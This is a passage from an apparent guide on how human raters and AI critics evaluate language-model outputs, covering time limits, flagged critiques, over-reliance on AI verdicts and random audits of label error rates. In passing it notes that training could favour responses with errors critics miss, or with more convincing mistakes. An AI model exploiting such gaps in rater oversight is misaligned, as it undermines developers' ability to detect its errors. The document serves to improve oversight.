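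The timed workers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time and the untimed workers 91.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so if the timed workers guessed at random whenever they couldn't find the answer, they found it for about 31% of the questions.

The design exaggerates the gap between timed and untimed workers. Question writers earned a bonus for each question that most timed workers got wrong, as long as untimed workers agreed on the answer. The gold label was a majority vote of the writer and the untimed workers, so the untimed workers' answers helped set the labels they were scored against. When three new people answered each of 367 questions without a time limit, their majority matched the gold label 93.5% of the time. This suggests that the labels are sound, although a majority usually does better than one person. Both conditions used the same pool of 45 qualified workers, and Pang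 and colleagues do not describe assigning them at random.

Practice made up for some of the missing time. The timed workers scored 39.5% in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they became better at searching.

### When a short limit helps

By contrast, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that time limits improved the overall quality of crowdworkers' judgments. The workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic, either under various time limits or with none, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of editorial assessors. Quality was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

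In his thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena suggests that too much time may let workers get distracted or attract lazy ones, while too little prevents an accurate judgment. A limit could therefore improve the results by keeping people focused or by changing who takes the job. For example, someone deciding whether an article is about solar panels has everything they need on the screen, and their first impression is often right. Another two minutes would mostly give them time to lose focus or abandon a correct answer.

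The QuALITY results support this explanation. Pang and colleagues also included questions that a keyword search could settle, such as who spoke a particular line, and workers answered 83.8% of these correctly in the same 45 seconds. The limit lowered accuracy mostly on questions that required understanding more of the passage.

A rater can tell in half a minute whether an AI response is in the right language or answers the question, and a short time limit might even help with these judgments. But checking whether a cited study supports a medical claim means opening the study and finding the passage. If time runs out first, even a focused rater has only an impression of the claim. Developers therefore can't assume that a short limit that works for rating tone will also work for rating factual accuracy.

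### How fast reviewers read code

Programmers face a similar choice when they review code for defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed 371 programs in one dataset and 246 in another, written by developers who recorded their time and defects under a method called the Personal Software Process. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after accounting for each developer's ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

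At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line and would cover about 33 lines in the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed per program. Even careful reviewers missed up to half of the defects in code.

These developers chose their own speed, so the data can't prove that slowing down caused the better results. A developer having a bad day might both hurry and overlook things. Controlling for ability removes some of this problem, but it doesn't account for day-to-day differences.

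AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most. It bases this advice on the number of defects found per line, which is a weaker measure because reviewers may go quickly through simple code that has few defects. They would then report few per line even if they caught every one.

### Why recorded time is a poor guide

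Developers already have logs of how long raters spend on each item, but it is hard to tell from them how much extra time improves accuracy, mainly because raters spend longer on hard items. Suppose raters take five minutes on easy items and get 90% right, and take 20 minutes on hard ones and get 65% right. In the logs, slower labels would be less accurate, but cutting the time on hard items to five minutes might lower accuracy on them to 50%.

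Logged time also includes idle time. A rater who leaves an item open during a phone call looks thorough, and capped pay gives a rater who finishes early a reason to wait until the AET is up. An expert who recognises an error at once will look careless by comparison. Even a perfect record of active minutes wouldn't show whether a rater spent ten minutes opening sources or rereading the response.

A developer can avoid these problems by assigning time at random. The studies above varied time or speed for passages, documents and code, not AI outputs, so a developer who wants a figure for its own raters would need to run a randomized trial. The developer could plant known errors in a set of responses and give each rater either 15 or 30 minutes, chosen at random for each item. The comparison should use the time raters were allowed, not the time they took, because raters who finish early may have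 had easier items.

The trial needn't be large. In the earlier worked example, the chance of catching a single error was 0.16 with 15 minutes and 0.40 with 30. If the true difference were that large, a trial with about 54 items per group, or about 40 hours of rating in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would need more items if the difference were smaller or if a few raters rated most of the items.

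### Comparisons that take more than an hour

Some projects pay for long reviews. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a financial spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts from the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first comparison on a given task took 109 minutes, presumably because the expert had to study the request and its reference files first.

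Two experts judging the same output agreed 71% of the time. This measure gives full credit when they make the same choice and half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Two people flipping coins would score 50%. If each comparison has one right answer, nobody calls a tie and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means each expert is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time.

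But some of the disagreement is probably about taste, since the experts also considered style, layout and format. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed GPT-5's work from comparisons it had lost. In about 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's version was better than the human's. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, an hour of expert attention may therefore settle fewer comparisons.

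Patwardhan and colleagues did not vary the grading time, so their results don't show what difference the hour made. Experts given 15 minutes might have agreed just as often, for example by judging the layout. Agreement rates wouldn't show how much the experts checked anyway, since experts can also agree because they skipped the same checks.

At the median wages Patwardhan and colleagues used, 109 minutes of review costs $86. They generated three outputs per task for each model and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model over 220 tasks. Even at one hour per comparison, grading a single model would cost about $94,000.

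### More minutes, more raters or more items

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more minutes per item, more raters per item or more items. Most research on this choice compares adding raters with adding items. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate is to collect one label each on as many examples as possible. A second label on the same example only reduces the noise in the first, while a label on a new example also shows how the classifiers perform on that example. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar pattern in real ratings, where rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

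Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached a different conclusion for matters of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used datasets in which many people had judged, for example, whether a comment was toxic or a chatbot conversation was safe. They simulated one model that answered just as the human raters did and another that was less accurate, then tested how reliably the ratings could tell the two apart. They varied the total from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from one to 500. For every dataset, at least one measure of performance needed no more than 1,000 ratings to do this reliably, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The same group's earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that even five to ten responses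 per item were too few for many common measures.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the right split between items and raters per item depends on the question. More items generally help more when a developer wants to know whether a model matches the majority view, but measuring how opinion is spread requires more raters per item. Checking for factual errors is closer to the first case, because each check has one right answer. All these studies treat the quality of a single rating as fixed, but a developer can also change it by paying raters to spend more time on each item.

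The table adds this option, using the earlier example of two 500-word responses with 50 claims. It assumes the developer has 50 hours of rating time to find out which of two models is better, exactly one response in each pair contains an error, and the better model gives the correct response in 60% of pairs. Raters who miss the error choose at random. The last two columns show the approximate chance of identifying the better model.

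| Use of 50 hours | Items | Every error requires a check | Half of the errors are obvious on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, one rater (reading only) | 600 | 50% | 99% |
| 15 minutes, one rater | 200 | 67% | 95% |
| 15 minutes, three raters, majority vote | 66 | 65% | 84% |
| 30 minutes, one rater | 100 | 79% | 92% |
| 55 minutes, one rater (checks every claim) | 54 | 88% | 91% |

The developer does best with a few items that raters check completely when every error requires a check, and with many quick ratings when half of the errors are obvious on reading. Doubling the minutes per item halves the number of items, so it is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of catching an error by more than the square root of two, about 1.41. Going from 15 minutes to 30 multiplies that chance by 2.5 when every error requires a check, but by only about 1.2 when half of the errors are obvious.

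Hiring three raters for the same item is never the best choice in this example, although it may still help identify careless raters. If flawed responses look better than correct ones, collecting more rushed labels only reinforces the bias, while giving raters more time per item can correct it.

The table also assumes that the three raters independently choose which claims to check. If all three skip the same claims, the second and third raters add no coverage. A simulation that draws ratings independently, as Pandita and colleagues' does, can't show this problem. To look for shared habits, a developer would need to know which rater gave which label, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that public benchmarks often omit this information.

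Assigning each rater a different part of the response removes the overlap. Three raters with 15 minutes each could then check 30 of the 50 claims. One rater with 45 minutes could check 40, because only one person has to read the text. Splitting the response also means the developer has to combine the raters' findings instead of their votes. In a vote, the two raters who hadn't checked a false claim could outvote the one who found it.

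### Time scaled to length and stakes

Many contractors set one limit for a whole type of task, even if some items are ten times longer than others. Under the earlier assumptions, the time needed to reach a chosen coverage c is

$$T = R + cN\tau$$

where R is the reading time, N the number of claims and τ the time per check. To verify half of the claims, a rater would need six minutes for a pair with 200 words and ten claims, 30 minutes for the pair in the running example, and an hour for one twice as long.

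Those three items take 96 minutes in total, and the rater checks 80 of their 160 claims. If the contractor instead allowed 32 minutes for each item, the rater would check only 59 claims. They would finish the shortest item with 21 minutes unused but check only 22 of the 100 claims in the longest.

The code review advice already scales time with length. At 200 lines an hour, a 50-line change gets 15 minutes and a 200-line change gets an hour. GDPval suggests that review time could instead depend on how long the work took to do. Its tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and a first review lasted a little over a quarter as long. Those experts could take their time, so the figure doesn't establish the minimum a review needs. A developer can also test several limits on a small group first, as *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions (2022)*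 did in a study whose judges had 90 seconds to examine a passage and the arguments about it.

Word count is a crude way to set the time, because it would allow more minutes for padding and fewer for a dense paragraph of statistics. The number of claims is a better measure, though a person or program has to count them first. If pay rises with the estimated time, raters will prefer items whose time the contractor has overestimated.

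Stakes matter as well as length. Suppose a check takes one minute at $20 an hour, 2% of claims are false and the rater recognises 80% of the false ones. Each check then costs 33 cents and has a 1.6% chance of catching an error, so it is worth making if an error would do more than about $21 of damage. If a check takes three minutes, the threshold is about $63. A wrong film date would probably do less damage than either figure, but a wrong medication dose would do far more. In the GDPval follow-up, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of such mistakes.

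### Letting raters answer "not verified"

Whatever limits a developer sets, some raters will finish without checking what matters, and most rating forms still require a verdict. Pang and colleagues told their timed workers to make an educated guess, counted blank answers as wrong and warned that workers who left too many blanks would lose access to the work. These rules make sense for measuring how hard a question is, but the recorded answers don't distinguish workers who found the answer from those who guessed.

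Raters could instead mark a claim or a whole comparison as "not verified". Suppose 100 raters each have 15 minutes for a pair with one hidden error, and guess at random if they don't find it. On average, 16 find the error and choose the correct response, while the other 84 split evenly, so the correct response wins by 58 votes to 42. If the 84 could answer "not verified", it would win by 16 to 0. The margin is the same, but the votes no longer include guesses, and the developer learns that most raters ran out of time.

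Answering "not verified" becomes the fastest way to make money if it pays as much as a verdict, but raters will keep guessing if it pays nothing. Suppose a contractor tests raters on gold questions and pays $1 for a correct choice, nothing for a wrong one and 60 cents for "not verified". A rater should then choose a response only when more than 60% sure it is correct. But someone who does no work would collect 60 cents per question, while a rater who spends 15 minutes checking, finds the error 16% of the time and otherwise answers "not verified" would average about 66 cents. The contractor would have to pay much more for errors found, or ask raters to list the claims they checked and the sources they opened.

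A list would also be more informative than a single "not verified" for the whole item. If a rater runs out of time after confirming 10 of 50 claims, the next rater could start with the eleventh. Developers should be careful about discarding unverified items, because these will mostly be the long and difficult ones, and a model trained on the rest would learn mainly from responses that were easy to check.

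## Critiques and flags that direct a rater's attention

A developer can give raters the same amount of time and have a language model point out the parts of a response that are probably wrong. The model can mark a passage (a flag) or explain in writing what is wrong with it (a critique). The rater still makes the final decision.

### What a flag changes

In the earlier 15-minute example, the rater can check ten of the 50 claims and has a 16% chance of catching a single error. Suppose a model flags five claims, and the false claim is among them 70% of the time. Each flag comes with a source, so checking it takes half a minute instead of a minute. The rater finishes the flags in two and a half minutes and has time for seven or eight other claims. Coverage rises only from 20% to 25%, but the chance of catching the error rises from 16% to 60%.

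Suppose a rater without flags checks a fraction c of the claims and recognizes an error in a checked claim with probability s. The chance of catching a given error is then cs. If the rater instead checks all the flagged claims and nothing else, the chance is qs, where q is the probability that the model flags the error. A model that flags a third of all errors would therefore help a rater who can check only a fifth of the claims, but it would harm a rater who would otherwise have checked half of them and now checks only the flagged ones.

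### Early experiments with written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries. Raters received a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and wrote down as many flaws as they could find, with no time limit. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

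Some of the summaries were written by people who had hidden a flaw in them. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them, and took about as long per summary either way. The critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters. But assisted raters wrote more critiques overall, with valid ones rising from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Saunders and colleagues had first tried helping raters compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. Their results therefore concern finding flaws, and may not carry over to preference labels.

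Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. Those contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per example, so a short deadline doesn't explain the difference. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to the fact that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

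Other contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own reviews, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they probably helped mainly by filtering out its mistakes.

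McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, they showed the answer and critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic singled out, which were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique.

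Neither study tested whether better reviews lead to a better model. McAleese and colleagues assumed that they would, but warned that critics could add consistent biases of their own to the labels.

### Finding more errors or inventing them

A critic that reports more problems usually finds more real errors, but it also reports more errors that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would help raters most.

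The best setting depends partly on the rater's time. Suppose the critic in the 15-minute example flags 40 of the 50 claims, and the false claim is among them 95% of the time. The rater has ten minutes for checking, which is enough for only 20 of the flags. The rater's chance of catching the error falls from 0.60 to 0.38, even though the critic misses fewer errors. A rater who believes a false alarm may also choose the worse response.

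Existing models are far from perfect at marking the right passages. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark translation errors, mistakes in texts generated from data, and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, though they made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less. Asking one model, Llama 3.3, to reason before answering reduced the average number of passages it marked per text from 2.4 to 0.8. Its score for matching the reference annotations fell by more than half, because it often found arguments for leaving real errors unmarked.

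### Showing the evidence or the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a model's work to show the rater. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, with gold labels from specially trained raters, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority vote of crowdworkers.

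The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

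The researchers then gave separate groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI's output. Individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences was 67.3% with no assistance and 73.3% with search results and quoted evidence. No other version significantly improved accuracy. The reason can be seen in the table, which separates the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
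|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | roughly 43% (implied by their regression) |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts often agreed with it when it was wrong, a problem called over-reliance. They did so despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading. Adding a confidence score did not solve the problem.

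If these rates held for other sentences, showing raters the AI's verdict would give better results than showing only the evidence whenever the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. But the rater might then add nothing. If the AI was right 90% of the time, raters who saw its verdicts would be right about 82% of the time, so the developer would do better to use those verdicts directly.

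In a follow-up, a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Many of these raters had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. In a later round, unassisted raters reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than those working alone.

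Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the raters also slowed down. They spent an average of about 2.4 minutes on each sentence in the first round and 4.6 minutes in the last. The last-round average includes groups who also had the AI's output to read, so the unassisted raters may not have slowed down. If they did, longer checks could explain some of the improvement.

### Experts as auditors of disputed labels

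Huang and colleagues used AI verdicts differently in their study of research reports. In their procedure, called audit-then-score, experts first judge every claim alone. Their verdicts and written reasons form the first version of a benchmark, a set of reference answers for testing AI fact-checkers. The procedure then has four steps:

1. An AI fact-checker judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the recorded verdict, it must submit its own verdict with evidence and reasoning.
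3. An expert compares the two arguments and accepts the change only if the new one is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the fact-checker against that version.

The experts who had labelled the claims then audited three fact-checkers, one after another. Huang and colleagues told the experts that both they and the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them how good each fact-checker was. They used the hidden claims with known answers to measure the experts' progress.

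| Round | AI fact-checker | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

When the experts and the AI disagreed, the experts usually settled on the correct verdict rather than simply deferring to the AI. The published percentages match the first audit round, where they imply 63 disputes over the 143 hidden claims. The AI was right in 40 of these disputes, and the experts changed their verdict in 32 of those. The experts had been right in the other 23 and kept their verdict in 19. After the audit, they were more accurate than they had been alone, and more accurate than the AI alone, which was right about 73% of the time.

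Experts can provide most of the benefit by auditing only some of the disagreements. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the experts had audited a random share of the disagreements in each round. After three rounds, accuracy would have reached 85.3% with half of them audited and 89.5% with three-quarters.

It is hard to tell what caused the improvement because several things changed at once during the audits. The experts had new evidence, spent more time on the disputed claims, and chose between two arguments instead of researching a claim from scratch. Huang and colleagues do not describe a comparison group that rechecked the claims without the AI's evidence.

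Extra time probably wasn't the main reason the experts corrected so many mistakes. The first audit took about a third as long as the original labelling, and they spent roughly half as long on each claim as they had the first time. They seem unlikely to have made so many corrections in that time without new information. But the disputes also directed their attention to particular claims, which simply giving them more time would not do.

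The importance of evidence is better supported. When Huang and colleagues replaced the experts with AI auditors, a weaker model auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They concluded that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did. The crowdworkers in Jain and colleagues' study also gained six percentage points from evidence alone, while still working as labellers. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the experts' gain of almost 20 points, because the people and the claims were different.

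The change of role may also have helped, since weighing two written arguments is often easier than finding the evidence for one. A researcher could separate these effects by giving one group of experts extra time with no new material, a second group the AI's evidence without its verdict, and a third the full dispute.

The gains may also have looked larger than they would elsewhere because most of the hidden claims were false, so experts who only became more suspicious would have scored better. Experts had little reason to become more suspicious with the first fact-checker, because about 42% of the claims it accepted in the whole test set were unsupported.

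### Errors that nobody flags

The main objection to flags is that raters may check only the flagged parts of a response and miss any error the model fails to flag. In the 15-minute example, an unassisted rater has a 16% chance of catching an error of a kind that the model never flags. A rater who checks the five flags first and then keeps looking has a 13% chance, and one who stops after the flags has no chance. Average accuracy can rise even as raters miss these errors. Training could then favour responses with the kind of error that the model doesn't flag.

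Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether flags narrow people's attention. They planted 48 defects in short programs, and 29 developers completed 72 reviews. The developers reviewed some programs alone, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and the rest starting from a review that listed every planted defect.

Developers who started from a review focused mostly on the parts of the code it mentioned, while those working alone commented on a wider range. Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Those who started from a review found more minor defects than those working alone, but did not find a larger number of serious ones. Even a complete list of issues saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

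The experiment confirms that flags change where people look, but it doesn't establish that developers missed more of the serious defects as a result. It included only 72 reviews, so it could have failed to detect a moderate increase in missed defects. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), some practitioners also worried that automated reviews missed critical issues that a person would have caught.

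Huang and colleagues' results show shared misses more clearly. After the first audit, 28 of the hidden claims still had the wrong verdict. On 16 of these, the expert and the AI had made the same mistake, so there was no dispute to audit. A better fact-checker in a later round could still expose such errors, but experts who reviewed only the disagreements with the first fact-checker would not have rechecked them.

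Having raters record their own judgment before they see any flags might reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it did, but they didn't test it themselves. Huang and colleagues' experts judged the claims alone first, and the AI later misled them on only four of the 23 hidden claims where they had been right and it had been wrong. But they were specialists with far more time than crowdworkers, so the order of the steps may not be the reason.

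Raters can look for errors themselves before turning to the flags without spending extra time. If the 15-minute rater spends seven and a half minutes on claims they choose themselves and the last two and a half on the flags, the chance of catching the error is still about 0.60. But people may not like working this way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start with the AI's review instead of requesting help as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

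Another remedy is to withhold the model's conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Jain and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by showing raters only evidence. They also tried showing raters an AI argument for each verdict. This prevented over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group. These raters had about twice as much text to read as in the next longest version and may have ignored it.

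None of these experiments required raters to check randomly chosen claims that the model hadn't flagged. Such checks would catch few errors in any one response, but over many responses they would show which kinds of errors the model misses. A developer could also plant errors in unflagged passages to test whether raters still read them critically.

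## Drawing a random sample of labels for deep audit

Random checks can also measure how accurate a finished set of labels is. In a deep audit, a developer draws some of the labels at random and has skilled people judge those items again, slowly and with every source they need. The label error rate (ε) is the share of quick labels that such an audit would reverse. A developer can use a few hundred audited labels to judge whether to trust a result based on many thousands of quick ones.

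### How an audit works

The developer first decides which labels the audit covers, for example every comparison of a new model with an old one that raters finished in September. The labels should be in the form the developer will use, so if it merges three ratings into one label, auditors should test the merged label. If the developer drops items on which raters disagreed, the audit's results apply only to the items that remain.

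After the raters have finished, a random number generator picks the labels, so each has the same chance of selection and nobody can predict which ones auditors will see. Raters who knew that auditors looked at every hundredth label could save their effort for those. An item that turns out to be too hard should stay in the sample. Auditors can mark it "undecided", and the developer can report the error rate as a range. If auditors reverse 60 of 400 labels and can't decide on another 12, the error rate in the sample is between 15% and 18%.

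Auditors shouldn't see the first label, because it could sway them, much as the AI's verdicts swayed the crowdworkers in Jain and colleagues' experiments. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an AI system should apply a user's remembered preferences, used this design. Two annotators independently assessed 200 pairs of situations on sheets that hid the original labels and shuffled the order, and they could say they were uncertain. Both upheld the original label for 180 pairs and both reversed it for 16, or 8%. That figure is not an error rate for the full benchmark of 1,227 pairs, because the researchers had revised part of the sample.

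The auditors also need what the raters lacked, such as time to open the cited sources, tools to run code, or training in the subject. Even then, one auditor isn't enough. If an auditor is right 90% of the time and only 5% of the labels are wrong, the auditor would reverse 14% of the labels, mostly by mistake. Two auditors this accurate, working independently, would both wrongly reverse only 1% of the correct labels. They would disagree on 18% of all items, and a third person could settle those using the evidence both auditors wrote down.

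Auditors should record why they reversed each label. The rater may have missed a false claim, overlooked an instruction, or simply had different taste. More time could prevent the oversights, but probably not the differences in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater in a dataset called PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. A reversal on a question of taste may therefore reflect an unstable preference, so developers should count factual errors separately.

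### Why complaints and disagreements can't give the error rate

Auditing only the labels that someone has complained about, or on which raters disagree, finds errors efficiently but can't show how common they are. Suppose 15,000 of the 100,000 labels in a pool are wrong. People complain about 5,000 of the labels, and auditors find that 3,000 of those are wrong. The error rate is 60% among the labels people complained about, and the errors found make up 3% of the pool, but the pool's true error rate is 15%.

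The three shares are related by

$$\varepsilon = \frac{f\,\theta}{h}$$

where f is the share of labels that someone flags, θ is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and h is the share of all wrong labels that get flagged. Auditing the flagged labels gives f and θ. To learn h, the developer also has to audit some of the labels that nobody flagged.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured these shares for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled twice. The study used 103 image classifiers, including 66 trained on ImageNet labels. When all 66 disagreed with a label, it was wrong 61% of the time, compared with 11.1% across all the images. But those images made up 3.8% of the collection, which implies that they included about a fifth of the wrong labels. At least one of the 66 classifiers agreed with each of the other wrong labels.

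The gap is smaller but still large in preference data. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training comparisons. They flagged records that seemed to conflict with similar ones. An AI model judged 32.4% of the flagged records to be at fault, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen records. An estimate based only on the flagged records would have put the dataset's share of faulty records at about twice its actual level.

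Disagreement between raters is no better as a guide, because it can't reveal an error that they all missed.

### The error rate in 100,000 labels

In a hypothetical example, raters spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 labels, or about 16,700 hours in total. The developer draws 400 of these labels and spends two hours auditing each, including both auditors' time and the time to settle their disagreements. The audit takes 800 hours, which adds 4.8% to the total.

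The auditors reverse 60 labels, so the estimated error rate is 15%. The usual 95% interval for a sample of n labels is

$$\hat\varepsilon \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\varepsilon(1-\hat\varepsilon)}{n}} = 0.15 \pm 0.035$$

The pool therefore probably contains between 11,500 and 18,500 labels that auditors would reverse. The size of the pool hardly affects the precision. For a pool of a million labels, the same 400 audits would give the same interval in percentage terms and add less than half a percent to the hours. To halve the width of the interval, the developer would need four times as many audits.

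A developer who doesn't know the error rate can assume 50%, the rate that requires the largest sample. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used this formula to decide how many of its automatic labels people should review. For a margin of error of five percentage points, they needed to review 385 labels.

The interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't apply to next month's labels, which may come from other raters or a better model. It also leaves out the auditors' mistakes. Guo had one person label images from ImageNet-Hard, a set of especially difficult images, without seeing the original labels. The estimated share of wrong labels in part of that set was 41%, but rose to 57% after correcting for errors the annotator had missed. If auditors in the example missed errors at a similar rate, the true figure would be about 21% instead of 15%. Careful people can also apply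 different standards. The two relabellings of ImageNet put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%.

### Long and high-stakes items

An average error rate can hide which items have the most errors. Suppose 80 of the 400 audited labels come from the longest fifth of the items, and auditors reverse 28 of those 80 and 32 of the other 320. The error rate is then 35% for the longest items and 10% for the rest. A developer who saw only the 15% average might give every rater a little more time, although the longest items need most of it.

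Setting the number of audits for each group in advance is called stratified sampling. The groups can also be subjects, contractors, or labels with and without complaints. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups responses by how confident an AI judge was, and a developer could group human labels the same way if raters recorded how sure they were of each one.

With only 80 audits, the error rate for the longest items is quite uncertain. The developer can oversample these items, which means drawing more of them than their share of the pool. The table compares two ways to divide 400 audits.

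| Audits of longest fifth / other items | Longest fifth | Other items | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 320 | 35% ± 10.5 | 10% ± 3.3 | 15% ± 3.4 |
| 200 / 200 | 35% ± 6.6 | 10% ± 4.2 | 15% ± 3.6 |

The second division gives a much better figure for the long items and costs almost no precision overall. But the developer can no longer just count reversals. Auditors would reverse 70 long labels and 20 others, and 90 out of 400 is 22.5%, which is too high because the sample contains too many long items. Each audited label has to count for the number of labels it represents:

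$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\frac{e_i}{p_i}$$

Here M is the size of the pool, e is 1 if auditors reversed the label and 0 if not, and p is the label's chance of being drawn. Each long label had a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn, and each of the others had a 1 in 400 chance. The 70 reversals among long labels therefore stand for 7,000 labels and the 20 among the others stand for 8,000, for a total of 15,000, or 15% of the pool.

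*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors vote on answers from two models, and it uses the same kind of weight. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so its researchers divide each vote by the probability of showing that pair.

Too much oversampling makes the estimate of the overall error rate imprecise. With 380 audits for the longest fifth and 20 for everything else, that estimate would be uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

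### Correcting a headline result

Suppose the 100,000 labels compare a new model with an old one, and the new model wins 60% of them. The usual confidence interval treats every label as correct. With so many labels, it extends only 0.3 percentage points either way, which makes the lead look certain.

The error rate alone doesn't show how far the 60% is off, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. If 30 of the 60 reversals had gone against the new model and 30 in its favour, the estimate would stay at 60%. Suppose instead that 46 go against it and 14 in its favour, perhaps because its mistakes are more convincing. The developer can then correct the result by adding the average difference between the audited and quick labels in the sample:

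$$\hat\theta = \bar q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-q_j) = 0.60+\frac{14-46}{400} = 0.52$$

where q is 1 if the quick label favours the new model and 0 if it doesn't, g is the same for the audited label, and q̄ is the average of all 100,000 quick labels.

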